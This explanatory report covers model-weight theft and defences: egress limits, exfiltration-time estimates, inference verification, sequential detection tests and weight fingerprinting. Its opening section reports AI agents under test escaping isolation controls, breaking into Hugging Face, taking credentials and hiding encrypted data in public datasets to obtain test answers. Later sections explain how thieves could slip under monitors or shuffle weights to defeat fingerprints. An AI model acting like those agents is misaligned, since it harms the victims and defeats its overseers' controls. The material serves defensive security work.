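The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much work it takes to determine from logs what an attacker took. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions, which they had inferred might be on its site. The known losses involve datasets and credentials, and nobody has reported a theft of model weights.

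When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, it had not yet determined whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. On 27 July it published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the account's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that the only customer records they had read were operational metadata about searches.

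#### Where the evidence came from

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by matching records from its own platform with some of the agents' logs. While trying to stop the agents, the company had retrieved those logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. Without that luck, it would probably have had a much less complete picture, and most victims of theft can't expect to obtain the thief's logs.

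The figure of 17,600 is a count of recovered actions, so it can't include anything that left no trace in the logs the company had. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the actions failed, so the figure is not a count of successful thefts either. A Hugging Face employee told her that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a test mode that changes nothing.

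At least 4,900 of the 17,600 actions, more than a quarter, took place before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the agents entered production on 11 July.

The logs were also hard to read because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25 percent of the secrets, and the investigators recovered four times as many after reproducing the agents' encryption key. The company used an AI model to decode the data after commercial models had refused much of the work because it resembled hacking.

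Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warnings during the attack, but as noze explains, nobody put them together in time. The agents were active inside the company's infrastructure for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. At 10 gigabits per second, that would be enough time to copy the 2 TB model in the example more than 100 times. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

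#### Valid credentials in the attack

Much of the intrusion depended on credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted as real. The agents read a store of 136 keys, including a reusable key for Tailscale, the software that connected the company's internal network. Tailscale found no flaw in its product, since the agents had joined the network with a working key. The agents also obtained a signing key that let them create identity tokens, so a log could contain a valid token that the company had never issued.

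The agents used OpenAI's own Hugging Face credentials, among others. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because they had appeared in the attack. An alert for unfamiliar identities would have helped little against an intruder with so many familiar ones. A decoy key in the store of 136 might have worked better, because no legitimate program would have tried to use it.

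#### What "no bulk extraction" means

The agents reached more than the five customer datasets. Dubach also lists an internal database, production systems, secrets and a small number of code repositories, and says the agents had permission to change some of these. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, and the company found no unauthorised changes to the software it distributes. It first said that the five datasets held the answers to the test, but now says only that their names and files suggest a connection to it.

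Hugging Face also reported no bulk extraction from the internal database. Secondary accounts differ on how much this finding proves. According to noze, network flow logs, which record how much data machines exchange but not its contents, "rule out" bulk extraction. Dubach limits the result to the machines that Hugging Face examined, and warns that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data got out. Dubach's reading is safer because a flow log can be strong evidence against a large transfer over the connections it covers, but it can't exclude a transfer over other connections or a small one hidden in normal traffic.

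The agents had ways to make such small transfers. They sent results out through Hugging Face's public interface and hid data in public datasets on its site, where they could collect it later. In a log, this would look much like any other user's traffic. All 136 keys would probably fit in a file smaller than a photograph, so an intruder could take them all without bulk extraction.

Later evidence confirmed that some secrets had left Hugging Face's systems. In September 2026, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described material that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. Outside researchers found it and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and other data, including Hugging Face access keys. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face had cancelled the keys in July and said the material duplicated what it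 had already found, but it had not known about this set of links. The researchers also reported that the agents had searched the company's internal Slack messages.

None of this contradicts the finding about bulk extraction, but it shows why "nothing was taken" would have been a false summary. The strength of a finding of no bulk extraction depends on which logs the investigators had, which period and machines those logs covered, and whether the investigators could read them. To say that nothing was taken, they would have had to rule out every possible route out, including routes that nobody logged.

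The weaker statement is more useful for model weights than for keys. An intruder can hide 136 keys in a few web requests, but a 2 TB transfer is hard to hide. If complete flow logs show no such transfer, the owner could reasonably be confident that none took place over the connections they cover. But if a stolen key still opens the bucket, the thief can copy the weights later, connecting from somewhere else, so the owner needs to know when each key stopped working and to check the read logs up to that moment.

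## Detecting weights as they leave over the network

A thief who controls an inference server can copy the weights from its memory without causing an unusual entry in the storage log. To use the model elsewhere, the thief still has to get the copy out of the data centre, either on a drive or over a network. The owner can make the network route harder by limiting how much data leaves and by checking that the server's answers to users are the ones the model should have produced.

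### Why size helps the defender

A text inference server sends out very little data compared with what it holds. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text-only service receives 10 pages a day, or about 30,000 bytes. At that rate, the 2 TB model in the earlier example is as large as a day's text for 67 million users.

An owner can therefore cap outgoing data at roughly what users need. Brown and colleagues credit this proposal to Greenblatt (2024), who also suggested compressing answers so the cap could be even lower.

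A cap alone doesn't achieve much if the service is popular. A service with 100 million daily users would need to send about 3 TB of text a day. Under a cap that high, the 2 TB model could leave in 16 hours, compared with 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The theft would also use two thirds of a day's capacity, so users would probably notice that something was wrong.

The cap is much more effective if the owner also inspects the traffic and blocks everything that doesn't look like an ordinary answer. The thief then can't send the files openly and has to hide the data in answers to accounts they control, which receive only a small part of the total traffic.

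### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, and security software can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being caught.

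Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as more experimental than the other measures, many of which were already standard in the security industry. Setting up the limits forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step towards that.

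In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed the limits first among its notable security controls and described them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". By August it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights.

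These descriptions don't include the actual limits or any measured detection rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from Anthropic would take. According to the February report, the protections also aren't meant to stop some of the most capable attackers, including state programmes that specifically target the company and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights.

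### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues offer a simple formula for a thief who has taken over the inference servers and has to hide the weights in ordinary answers:

days = model size × compressed fraction ÷ (data per user per day × accounts × usable share)

The compressed fraction is the size of the thief's version divided by the size of the original. The usable share is the part of each answer that can carry stolen data. The researchers chose values that fit a model roughly like OpenAI's GPT-4.

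| Quantity | Value for a text-only service |
|---|---|
| Model size | 2.88 × 10^13 bits (1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each) |
| Data per user per day | 240,000 bits |
| Accounts the thief controls | 200,000, or 0.2 percent of 100 million daily users |
| Usable share | 0.1 |
| Compressed fraction | 1 for the original, 1/32 for the compressed version |
| Chance of detection per day | 0.1 percent |

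The thief can move

240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day,

so the original weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The compressed version would take about 188 days. The thief succeeds only by avoiding detection on every one of those days. The chance of that is 0.999^6,000, or about 0.25 percent, for the original and about 83 percent for the compressed version.

Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size raises the thief's chance of finishing under a cap from 0.25 to 83 percent, but the stolen model would perform worse. Brown and colleagues call this level of compression extreme, and they tested similar levels on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. After compression to slightly more than 1/32 of its size and some retraining, the model scored 48.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The original scored 56.5, and a model that started from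 random weights scored 25.6. A version compressed to about 1/14 of the original size scored 54.9. At that level of compression, the theft would take about 430 days, and the thief would have about a 65 percent chance of finishing.

Larger models may lose less quality when compressed, but the evidence is mostly how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers did not run full tests on the largest models they compressed. They also trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They saw more promise in watermarks that would help an owner trace a stolen copy.

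The output a service sends to its users can matter more than compression. The table below applies the formula to the other kinds of service that Brown and colleagues considered, with the same number of accounts.

| What the average user receives each day | Time for the original | Time at 1/32 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
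| The above and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A single image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, because an image contains far more data than 10 pages of text. These figures assume that the machines holding the language model can send data as fast as pictures and video require. An owner can avoid this by generating media on separate machines and allowing the language model's servers to send only text. The text limit would then apply to the weights even if the service also sends out a lot of video.

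### The assumed chance of detection

The 0.1 percent daily chance of detection is an assumption, and Brown and colleagues say the true value depends heavily on the situation. That value greatly affects the thief's chance of finishing the theft.

| Chance of detection per day | Original, 6,000 days | Compressed, 188 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 55 percent | 98 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.25 percent | 83 percent |
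| 1 percent | Practically zero | 15 percent |

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection is a bigger problem than choosing the wrong value for it. In the formula, a thief who doubles the number of accounts finishes in half the time and runs no extra risk on any given day. In practice, 200,000 accounts working together should be easier to notice than 2,000. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they left this out. With 2,000 accounts, even the compressed version would take about 51 years to steal, so a thief can't simply use fewer accounts to avoid notice.

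The formula also assumes that the chance of detection on each day is independent of the other days. In practice, a monitor that can't detect the thief's method on the first day may still be unable to on the 188th, so a slow theft might never be caught. But if a monitor adds up small pieces of evidence over time, its chance of detecting the theft should rise as the theft continues. The 83 percent is therefore not a forecast, but the formula is useful for comparing defences, such as a lower cap versus fewer accounts.

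### Replaying answers on a trusted machine

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The random choice depends on a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the process and should get the same answer. If a thief has altered an answer to carry data, the repeated answer will differ from it.

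This is the basis of inference verification. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a system that works in three steps:

1. The machine that passes answers to users logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted machine replays a random sample of these requests.
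3. The security team investigates any large differences.

The trusted machine can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of writing it again token by token, so checking an answer probably costs a third to a fifth as much as producing it. The owner also needs to check only a small fraction of answers. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and a thief has altered 1 percent of them, checking one message in 5,000 would turn up about 1,000 altered messages a day.

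#### Harmless differences

Uncompromised servers don't always reproduce the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On the chips that run AI models, the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling. The difference is tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs.

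At each position, the trusted machine takes the text the user received up to that point and works out which token should have come next. It doesn't generate its own answer to compare, because one changed token would normally change the rest of the answer. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding left more than one possible choice for only about 2 percent of tokens.

The researchers score each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it with that seed. They call a token "safe" if its score is high enough. A token with a low score is "suspicious" if the model still ranked it among the most likely choices, and "dangerous" if it did not.

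#### How much could still leak

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that anyone could send, by any method, in answers that the system would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, they put this limit at less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so a 1 TB model that could otherwise be stolen in a day would take over 200 days.

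Combining their result with the time formula gives a rough estimate. Brown and colleagues assumed that a thief could use 10 percent of each answer. If verification reduces this to 0.5 percent, the compressed model would take 3,750 days to steal instead of 188, and the thief's chance of finishing would fall from 83 percent to about 2 percent. The two papers may not measure this share in exactly the same way, but a reduction of roughly this size would still make a large difference.

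The false-positive rate is less clear. The paper's abstract puts it below 1 percent, while the body gives 0.01 percent. If the rate applies to individual tokens, as the method suggests, 1 percent would mean up to about five false flags in every 500-token answer, and 0.01 percent would mean one in every 20 answers. At either rate, a service with millions of users would produce too many false flags for a security team to investigate one by one.

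The limit on leakage also requires that the thief cannot reach the trusted machine or its log and cannot predict which answers the owner will check. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and side channels, which are indirect signals such as the timing of messages or a machine's power use. They see the system mainly as a way to move from RAND's SL3 to SL4.

### A test that adds up evidence

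A single odd token is weak evidence of theft, and a monitor that raises the alarm at the first one will eventually flag an uncompromised server. Rinberg and colleagues left the owner to decide how to combine the scores over time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) proposed a rule for combining them.

Counting the answers that contain a mismatch doesn't work well, because 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model. How close the top two tokens were is more informative. Honest servers produced a mismatch roughly 10 to 40 percent of the time when the two were almost tied, but less than 0.1 percent of the time when one was clearly ahead.

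The test therefore watches for seven events. Each event is an answer containing a mismatch where the gap between the top two tokens was at least a certain size, and the required size differs from event to event. The owner measures how often honest answers trigger each event and uses a cautious upper estimate of that rate, called q. The evidence for each event starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

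new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer triggered the event and 0 otherwise. λ controls how strongly the test reacts. The test sets λ using only earlier answers, and keeps it at zero unless the event has been happening more often than q. The overall evidence is the average of the evidence for the seven events, and the alarm goes off when that average reaches 200.

For example, let q be 10 percent and λ be 5, the highest value the test allows in that case. An answer that triggers the event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If honest answers trigger the event 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is

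0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If a thief's changes raise the rate to 50 percent, the evidence grows by a factor of 2.75 for every two answers. One event can set off the alarm without help from the other six if its own evidence reaches 1,400, which would take about 15 answers at this rate.

The rule limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent over the monitor's whole life, however many answers it checks. Half of this comes from Ville's inequality, which implies that if the average multiplier is never above 1, evidence that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The other 0.5 percent allows for the chance that the owner underestimated the honest rates.

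The chance that a given alarm is false could be much higher than the 1 percent, because thefts are presumably very rare. A company that monitors thousands of honest servers separately could expect some false alarms and perhaps no real ones. A software bug or a change to the server can also set off the alarm.

#### What the test caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four open models with prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each model, they set up the test with 250 honest answers and tried it on another 250 prompts, both with and without a simulated theft. They then drew answers at random from each set of 250 to create 1,000 streams of 250 answers each.

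When the simulated thief did not know the seed, the test flagged all of the thief's streams for all four models, typically after only 6 to 14 answers. It never flagged an honest stream.

A thief who knows the seed can make changes only where harmless differences are common, which leaks less data but looks less suspicious. The researchers tested this strategy at three leakage rates for each model. The table shows the share of streams that the test flagged within 250 answers, with the leakage rate in bits per token in brackets.

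| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The test reliably caught the theft in only three of the 12 settings. It missed every stream in six settings and nearly every stream in two more. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatched tokens as those of the other two models, which made theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute this difference to the mixture-of-experts design.

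The leaks that the test misses are too slow to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than 500 trillion tokens to take the 2 TB model. But a 256-bit secret key could leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The test therefore protects weights much better than it protects the credentials that might give access to them.

For comparison, the researchers also tried raising the alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classified as dangerous. This rule missed every theft by a thief without the seed and flagged nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended it, so the result mainly shows that the choice of alarm rule matters.

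#### How far the results carry over

The 1,000 streams for each setting all come from the same 250 answers, so they are not 1,000 independent trials. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the 1 percent limit rests on mathematics that assumes later traffic resembles the honest traffic used to set up the test. An owner who changes the hardware or software, or whose users start asking different kinds of questions, may have to set up the test again. The server also has to be free of intruders whenever the test is set up, or the test will treat the thief's changes as normal.

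The experiments ran one request at a time, but a commercial server handles many at once. Rinberg and colleagues identify the varying number of requests as the most common source of harmless differences, so detection could be harder in practice than in these tests, even if the owner measures the honest rates correctly.

Anthropic has started using a form of inference verification. According to the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from a specific set of weights. It also began digitally signing all internal token traffic, which revealed one very rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has not reported catching a theft this way. The project's stated aim, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was to detect attackers who secretly modify a model after training, but the same kind of check could also help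 detect theft. Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both verification papers.

### Copies that never pass an inference server

Inference verification checks only the answers that a model gives, so it would not detect a thief who uses a stolen key to download all 400 files straight from the bucket. The download bypasses the inference servers, and the trusted machine would still find every answer correct.

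A cap on the inference servers' network wouldn't slow this download either, because the storage service has its own connection to the internet. It also wouldn't slow a copy from one bucket to another inside the provider's network. For these routes, the owner has to rely on storage logs and restrictions on the bucket itself. Training machines and backups that hold copies of the weights also need their own limits.

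Anthropic's February 2026 list includes two restrictions of this kind. One prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, which should stop a thief from copying them to their own bucket. The other rejects requests for sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. A thief with a stolen key would then have to work from a machine inside an approved network, and would still need a way past the limits on outgoing data.

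## Comparing a suspect model's weights with the original

If a theft gets past the storage logs and network controls, the owner may first learn of it when a suspiciously similar model appears elsewhere. The owner can compare the suspect model's weights with the original's after obtaining the files, which is easy when someone has posted them publicly. A competitor that keeps them on its own servers will probably release them only to a court or to an auditor both sides trust.

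### Hashes and exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common type, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a suspect file's hash matches the original's, the two files are identical for all practical purposes.

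The owner of the 2 TB model in the earlier example could hash all 400 files when it stores them. The list of hashes would take up about 26 kilobytes, and nobody could reconstruct the weights from it, so the owner could leave it with a third party. The third party could later confirm that the owner had the hashes of those files on the date it handed over the list.

A mismatch is much less informative. Changing one of the model's 16 trillion bits changes the hash of the file that contains it, although the other 399 files would still match. Converting the model to another format, or splitting it into files of a different size, changes every hash even if all the weights stay the same. A thief may do either without trying to hide anything.

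Quantisation also changes every hash. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares the weights themselves and has separate verdicts for exact and quantised copies. In a test, a version of the open model Mistral-7B stored at roughly 4 bits per weight instead of 16 scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

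### Why fine-tuned copies stay recognisable

A model's weights start as random numbers. Two models trained from different random starts end up with unrelated weights, even if their developers use the same design and data. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the new weights still resemble the originals.

A common measure of this resemblance is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the models are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures it between the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and several of its descendants.

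| Descendant of Llama 2 | Further training, in tokens | Cosine similarity to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 |

Unrelated models averaged 0.034 in another experiment. Even after very extensive further training, Llemma is far closer to Llama 2 than an unrelated model would be.

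Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because a distilled model doesn't inherit the original's weights.

### The permutation test

An owner who wants to accuse someone over a seemingly high similarity, such as 0.508, should know how likely that score would be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis here is that the two models started from independent random weights. Two models still count as independent under this definition if they share training data or if one was distilled from the other's answers.

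The test relies on a symmetry in language models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the layer adds together. Because the order of addition doesn't affect the total, anyone can reorder the units without changing the model's answers, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

The order of the units is also arbitrary, because it comes from the random starting weights. Ordinary training applies the same rule to every unit, so starting with the units in a different order would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Every reordered copy is therefore as likely a result of training as the owner's model.

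The test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the owner's model and the suspect model, unit by unit.
2. Make many copies of the owner's model, each with its hidden units in a new random order.
3. Measure the similarity between each copy and the suspect model.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real model, and calculate

p = (1 + that count) ÷ (1 + number of copies).

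Suppose the owner makes 999 copies. The real model has a similarity of 0.90 to the suspect, while none of the copies scores above 0.03. The p-value is

(1 + 0) ÷ (1 + 999) = 1/1,000.

If the models were independent, the real order would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked by fit to the suspect, so it would come first one time in 1,000. If 249 copies had scored at least as high as the real model, the p-value would be 250/1,000, or 0.25, and the owner would have no evidence of a connection.

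With 999 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, however similar the models are. An owner who tested 10,000 unrelated models would expect about 10 of them to get this p-value, so it doesn't mean there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the models are unrelated. This matters in wide searches, since Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir.

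#### Much smaller p-values

Making more copies lowers the limit, but each copy requires another full comparison. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster method. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while in independent models the pairing is random.

Ten units can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so a perfect match would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Real layers have thousands of units. A standard formula turns the agreement between the pairing and the original order into a p-value, and a second formula combines the p-values from all the layers.

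The p-values are exact if the owner's model meets the assumptions about its random initialization and training. Those assumptions would fail if, for example, the owner had set a different learning rate for each hidden unit according to its position, which would be unusual. The p-values require no assumptions about how the suspect model was trained, so the owner doesn't have to trust its developer.

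### Results for Llama models and Miqu

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related according to public documentation, and the tests identified all 69. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2.

| Model compared with Llama 2 | Related? | p-value from 99 reorderings | p-value from pairing hidden units by their weights |
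|---|---|---|---|
| The first Llama | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10^-308 or less |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10^-308 or less |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10^-308 or less |

The lowest possible p-value with 99 reorderings is 0.01, and 2.2 × 10^-308 is roughly the smallest number the software could represent at full precision. A p-value that small effectively rules out coincidence, but not human error, such as testing the wrong file.

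Llemma is the hardest of these cases. Zhu and colleagues put its further training at 750 billion tokens, which is 37.5 percent of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2 and slightly more than the figure in later papers. The models' answers were much less reliable than their weights for identifying where a model came from. Code Llama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

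The researchers also compared Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, with Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version, and the p-value was again 2.2 × 10^-308 or less. Two other models of the same design, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 when compared with Llama 2. The Miqu result agrees with what Mistral's chief executive said, that the company had built Miqu by retraining Llama 2.

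### How reordering defeats the exact test

A thief can use the same symmetry to hide a stolen model. Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning requires no further training and doesn't change the model's answers. The owner's original model then matches the suspect no better than the reordered copies do. The p-value could be anything from near 0 to 1, so a high p-value isn't evidence that a model is independent.

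Cosine similarity has the same weakness. When Tang and colleagues shuffled Llama 3.1-8B in several ways at once, its similarity to the unshuffled version fell to 0.04, which is what an unrelated model might score.

Zhu and colleagues' more robust test uses the two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", that each hidden unit has in most modern language models. The unit multiplies the results from the two sets. A thief who moves a unit's gate weights has to move its up weights to the same place, or the model stops working properly. The test matches units in one model with units in the other, first by their gate results and then by their up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree. In related models they should agree no matter how the thief has shuffled the units.

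The more robust test also works when the models have different sizes, and it can compare them layer by layer. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. An owner could use the same method to look for stolen layers when a thief has kept only part of a model.

The test does not give an exact p-value, but its score behaved like one in practice. Scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and every related pair scored close to zero. But 141 pairs are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If a given cut-off had a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent, there would still be about a one in four chance of no false alarms in 141 independent pairs. These pairs also share models, so they contain less information than 141 independent ones would.

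Zhu and colleagues also checked for false alarms in a difficult case by training two models with the same design and data but different random starts and data order. They compared the models at four points in training, and the more robust test gave scores of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. One low score among so many comparisons is not surprising, but an owner who treated anything below 0.05 as proof would have accused an innocent developer. Models that are related score so much lower that an owner can use a far stricter cut-off.

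To imitate a more determined thief, the researchers replaced one block of hidden units at a time in a descendant of Llama 2 and trained the replacement from scratch to do the same job. The test still detected the relationship, whichever of the 32 blocks they replaced. They acknowledge that they can't list every way to disguise a model, so a better disguise may exist.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) handles shuffled weights differently. It searches for the reordering that makes two models look most alike, then multiplies the p-value by the number of possible reorderings to correct for the search. The correction is huge, but related models match so closely that their p-values remain small. The p-value depends on an assumption about how the weights of unrelated models line up, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

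### Newer fingerprints

A fingerprint is a feature of a model that helps identify its copies and descendants. Three recent fingerprinting methods are designed to withstand both shuffling and heavy modification. SELF uses only the weights, while AttnDiff and TrFP run text through the model and record what happens inside it.

#### Singular values of attention weights

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) fingerprints a model using part of its attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. It multiplies two sets of these weights together so that shuffling and certain other disguises cancel out. It then computes singular values, which measure how strongly a grid of numbers stretches its inputs in different directions, and related numbers called eigenvalues. The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues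 from each of the first eight layers. If the total difference between two fingerprints is below 24, SELF counts the models as related.

SELF correctly classified 99.6 percent of comparisons among 65 models from seven families. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs, it detected 97.9 percent of related pairs. It failed mainly on a model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. A thief who blends a small part of a stolen model into another could avoid detection in the same way, though the result would also contain less of the stolen model.

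The researchers chose the threshold of 24 because it gave the best accuracy on those same 65 models, so accuracy on new models may be lower. On the 65 models, accuracy stayed above 99 percent for thresholds between 22 and 26. In a separate experiment, a version of Llama 2 with large parts removed scored 23.3, just under the threshold. The closest unrelated model scored 34.5.

SELF also matched three "distilled" models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. It matched them to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights DeepSeek had started from, not to R1. An investigator who saw only the word "distilled" could easily misread this as evidence that weight fingerprints detect distillation.

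#### Changes in attention

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model by giving it 60 pairs of texts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and recording how its attention shifts between the two versions. The researchers tested the method on 36 relatives of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.25, it flagged every relative but also 8 unrelated models. At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 relatives.

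#### Movement from layer to layer

TrFP, the fingerprint that Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, tracks how a model's internal representation of a text, a long list of numbers, changes from layer to layer. It measures the size of the change at each layer, how it compares with the previous layer's change, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. Shuffling the units doesn't affect these distances. The owner compares the two models' patterns for 200 texts, and a similarity of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

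TrFP made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs drawn from 56 models. When Tang and colleagues trained models specifically to evade it, the similarity fell sharply on texts the attacker had chosen but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret texts. The researchers caution that stronger attacks and other model designs need further study.

| Fingerprint and threshold | Related models or pairs found | Unrelated models or pairs flagged |
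|---|---|---|
| SELF, set for 1 percent false alarms | 97.9 percent | 1 percent |
| AttnDiff at 0.25 | 36 of 36 | 8 of 33 |
| AttnDiff at 0.90 | 28 of 36 | 0 of 33 |
| TrFP at 0.5 | 98 of 98 | 0 of 672 |

These figures come from different test sets, so they don't establish which fingerprint is best. Tang and colleagues tested AttnDiff, but not SELF, on their own pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, AttnDiff found every related pair but wrongly flagged 480 of the 672 unrelated ones. A higher threshold would probably have helped, since related pairs averaged 0.988 and unrelated ones 0.751. The error rates in the table all come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may not apply to a model with a trillion or more.

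### Why unrelated models can look alike

Like AttnDiff, other fingerprints based on a model's internal activity raise false alarms. Tang and colleagues found that REEF, an older example, flagged all 672 of their unrelated model pairs, and they identified two causes.

The first is a statistical bias in the similarity measure that REEF and AttnDiff both use. With 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, two sets of random data scored 0.976 out of 1. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

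Unrelated models still look similar under the corrected formula because training itself makes models more alike. Seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, which fell to 0.46 when the researchers replaced the models' weights with random numbers. Models that learn from similar text probably develop similar internal representations, even without copying.

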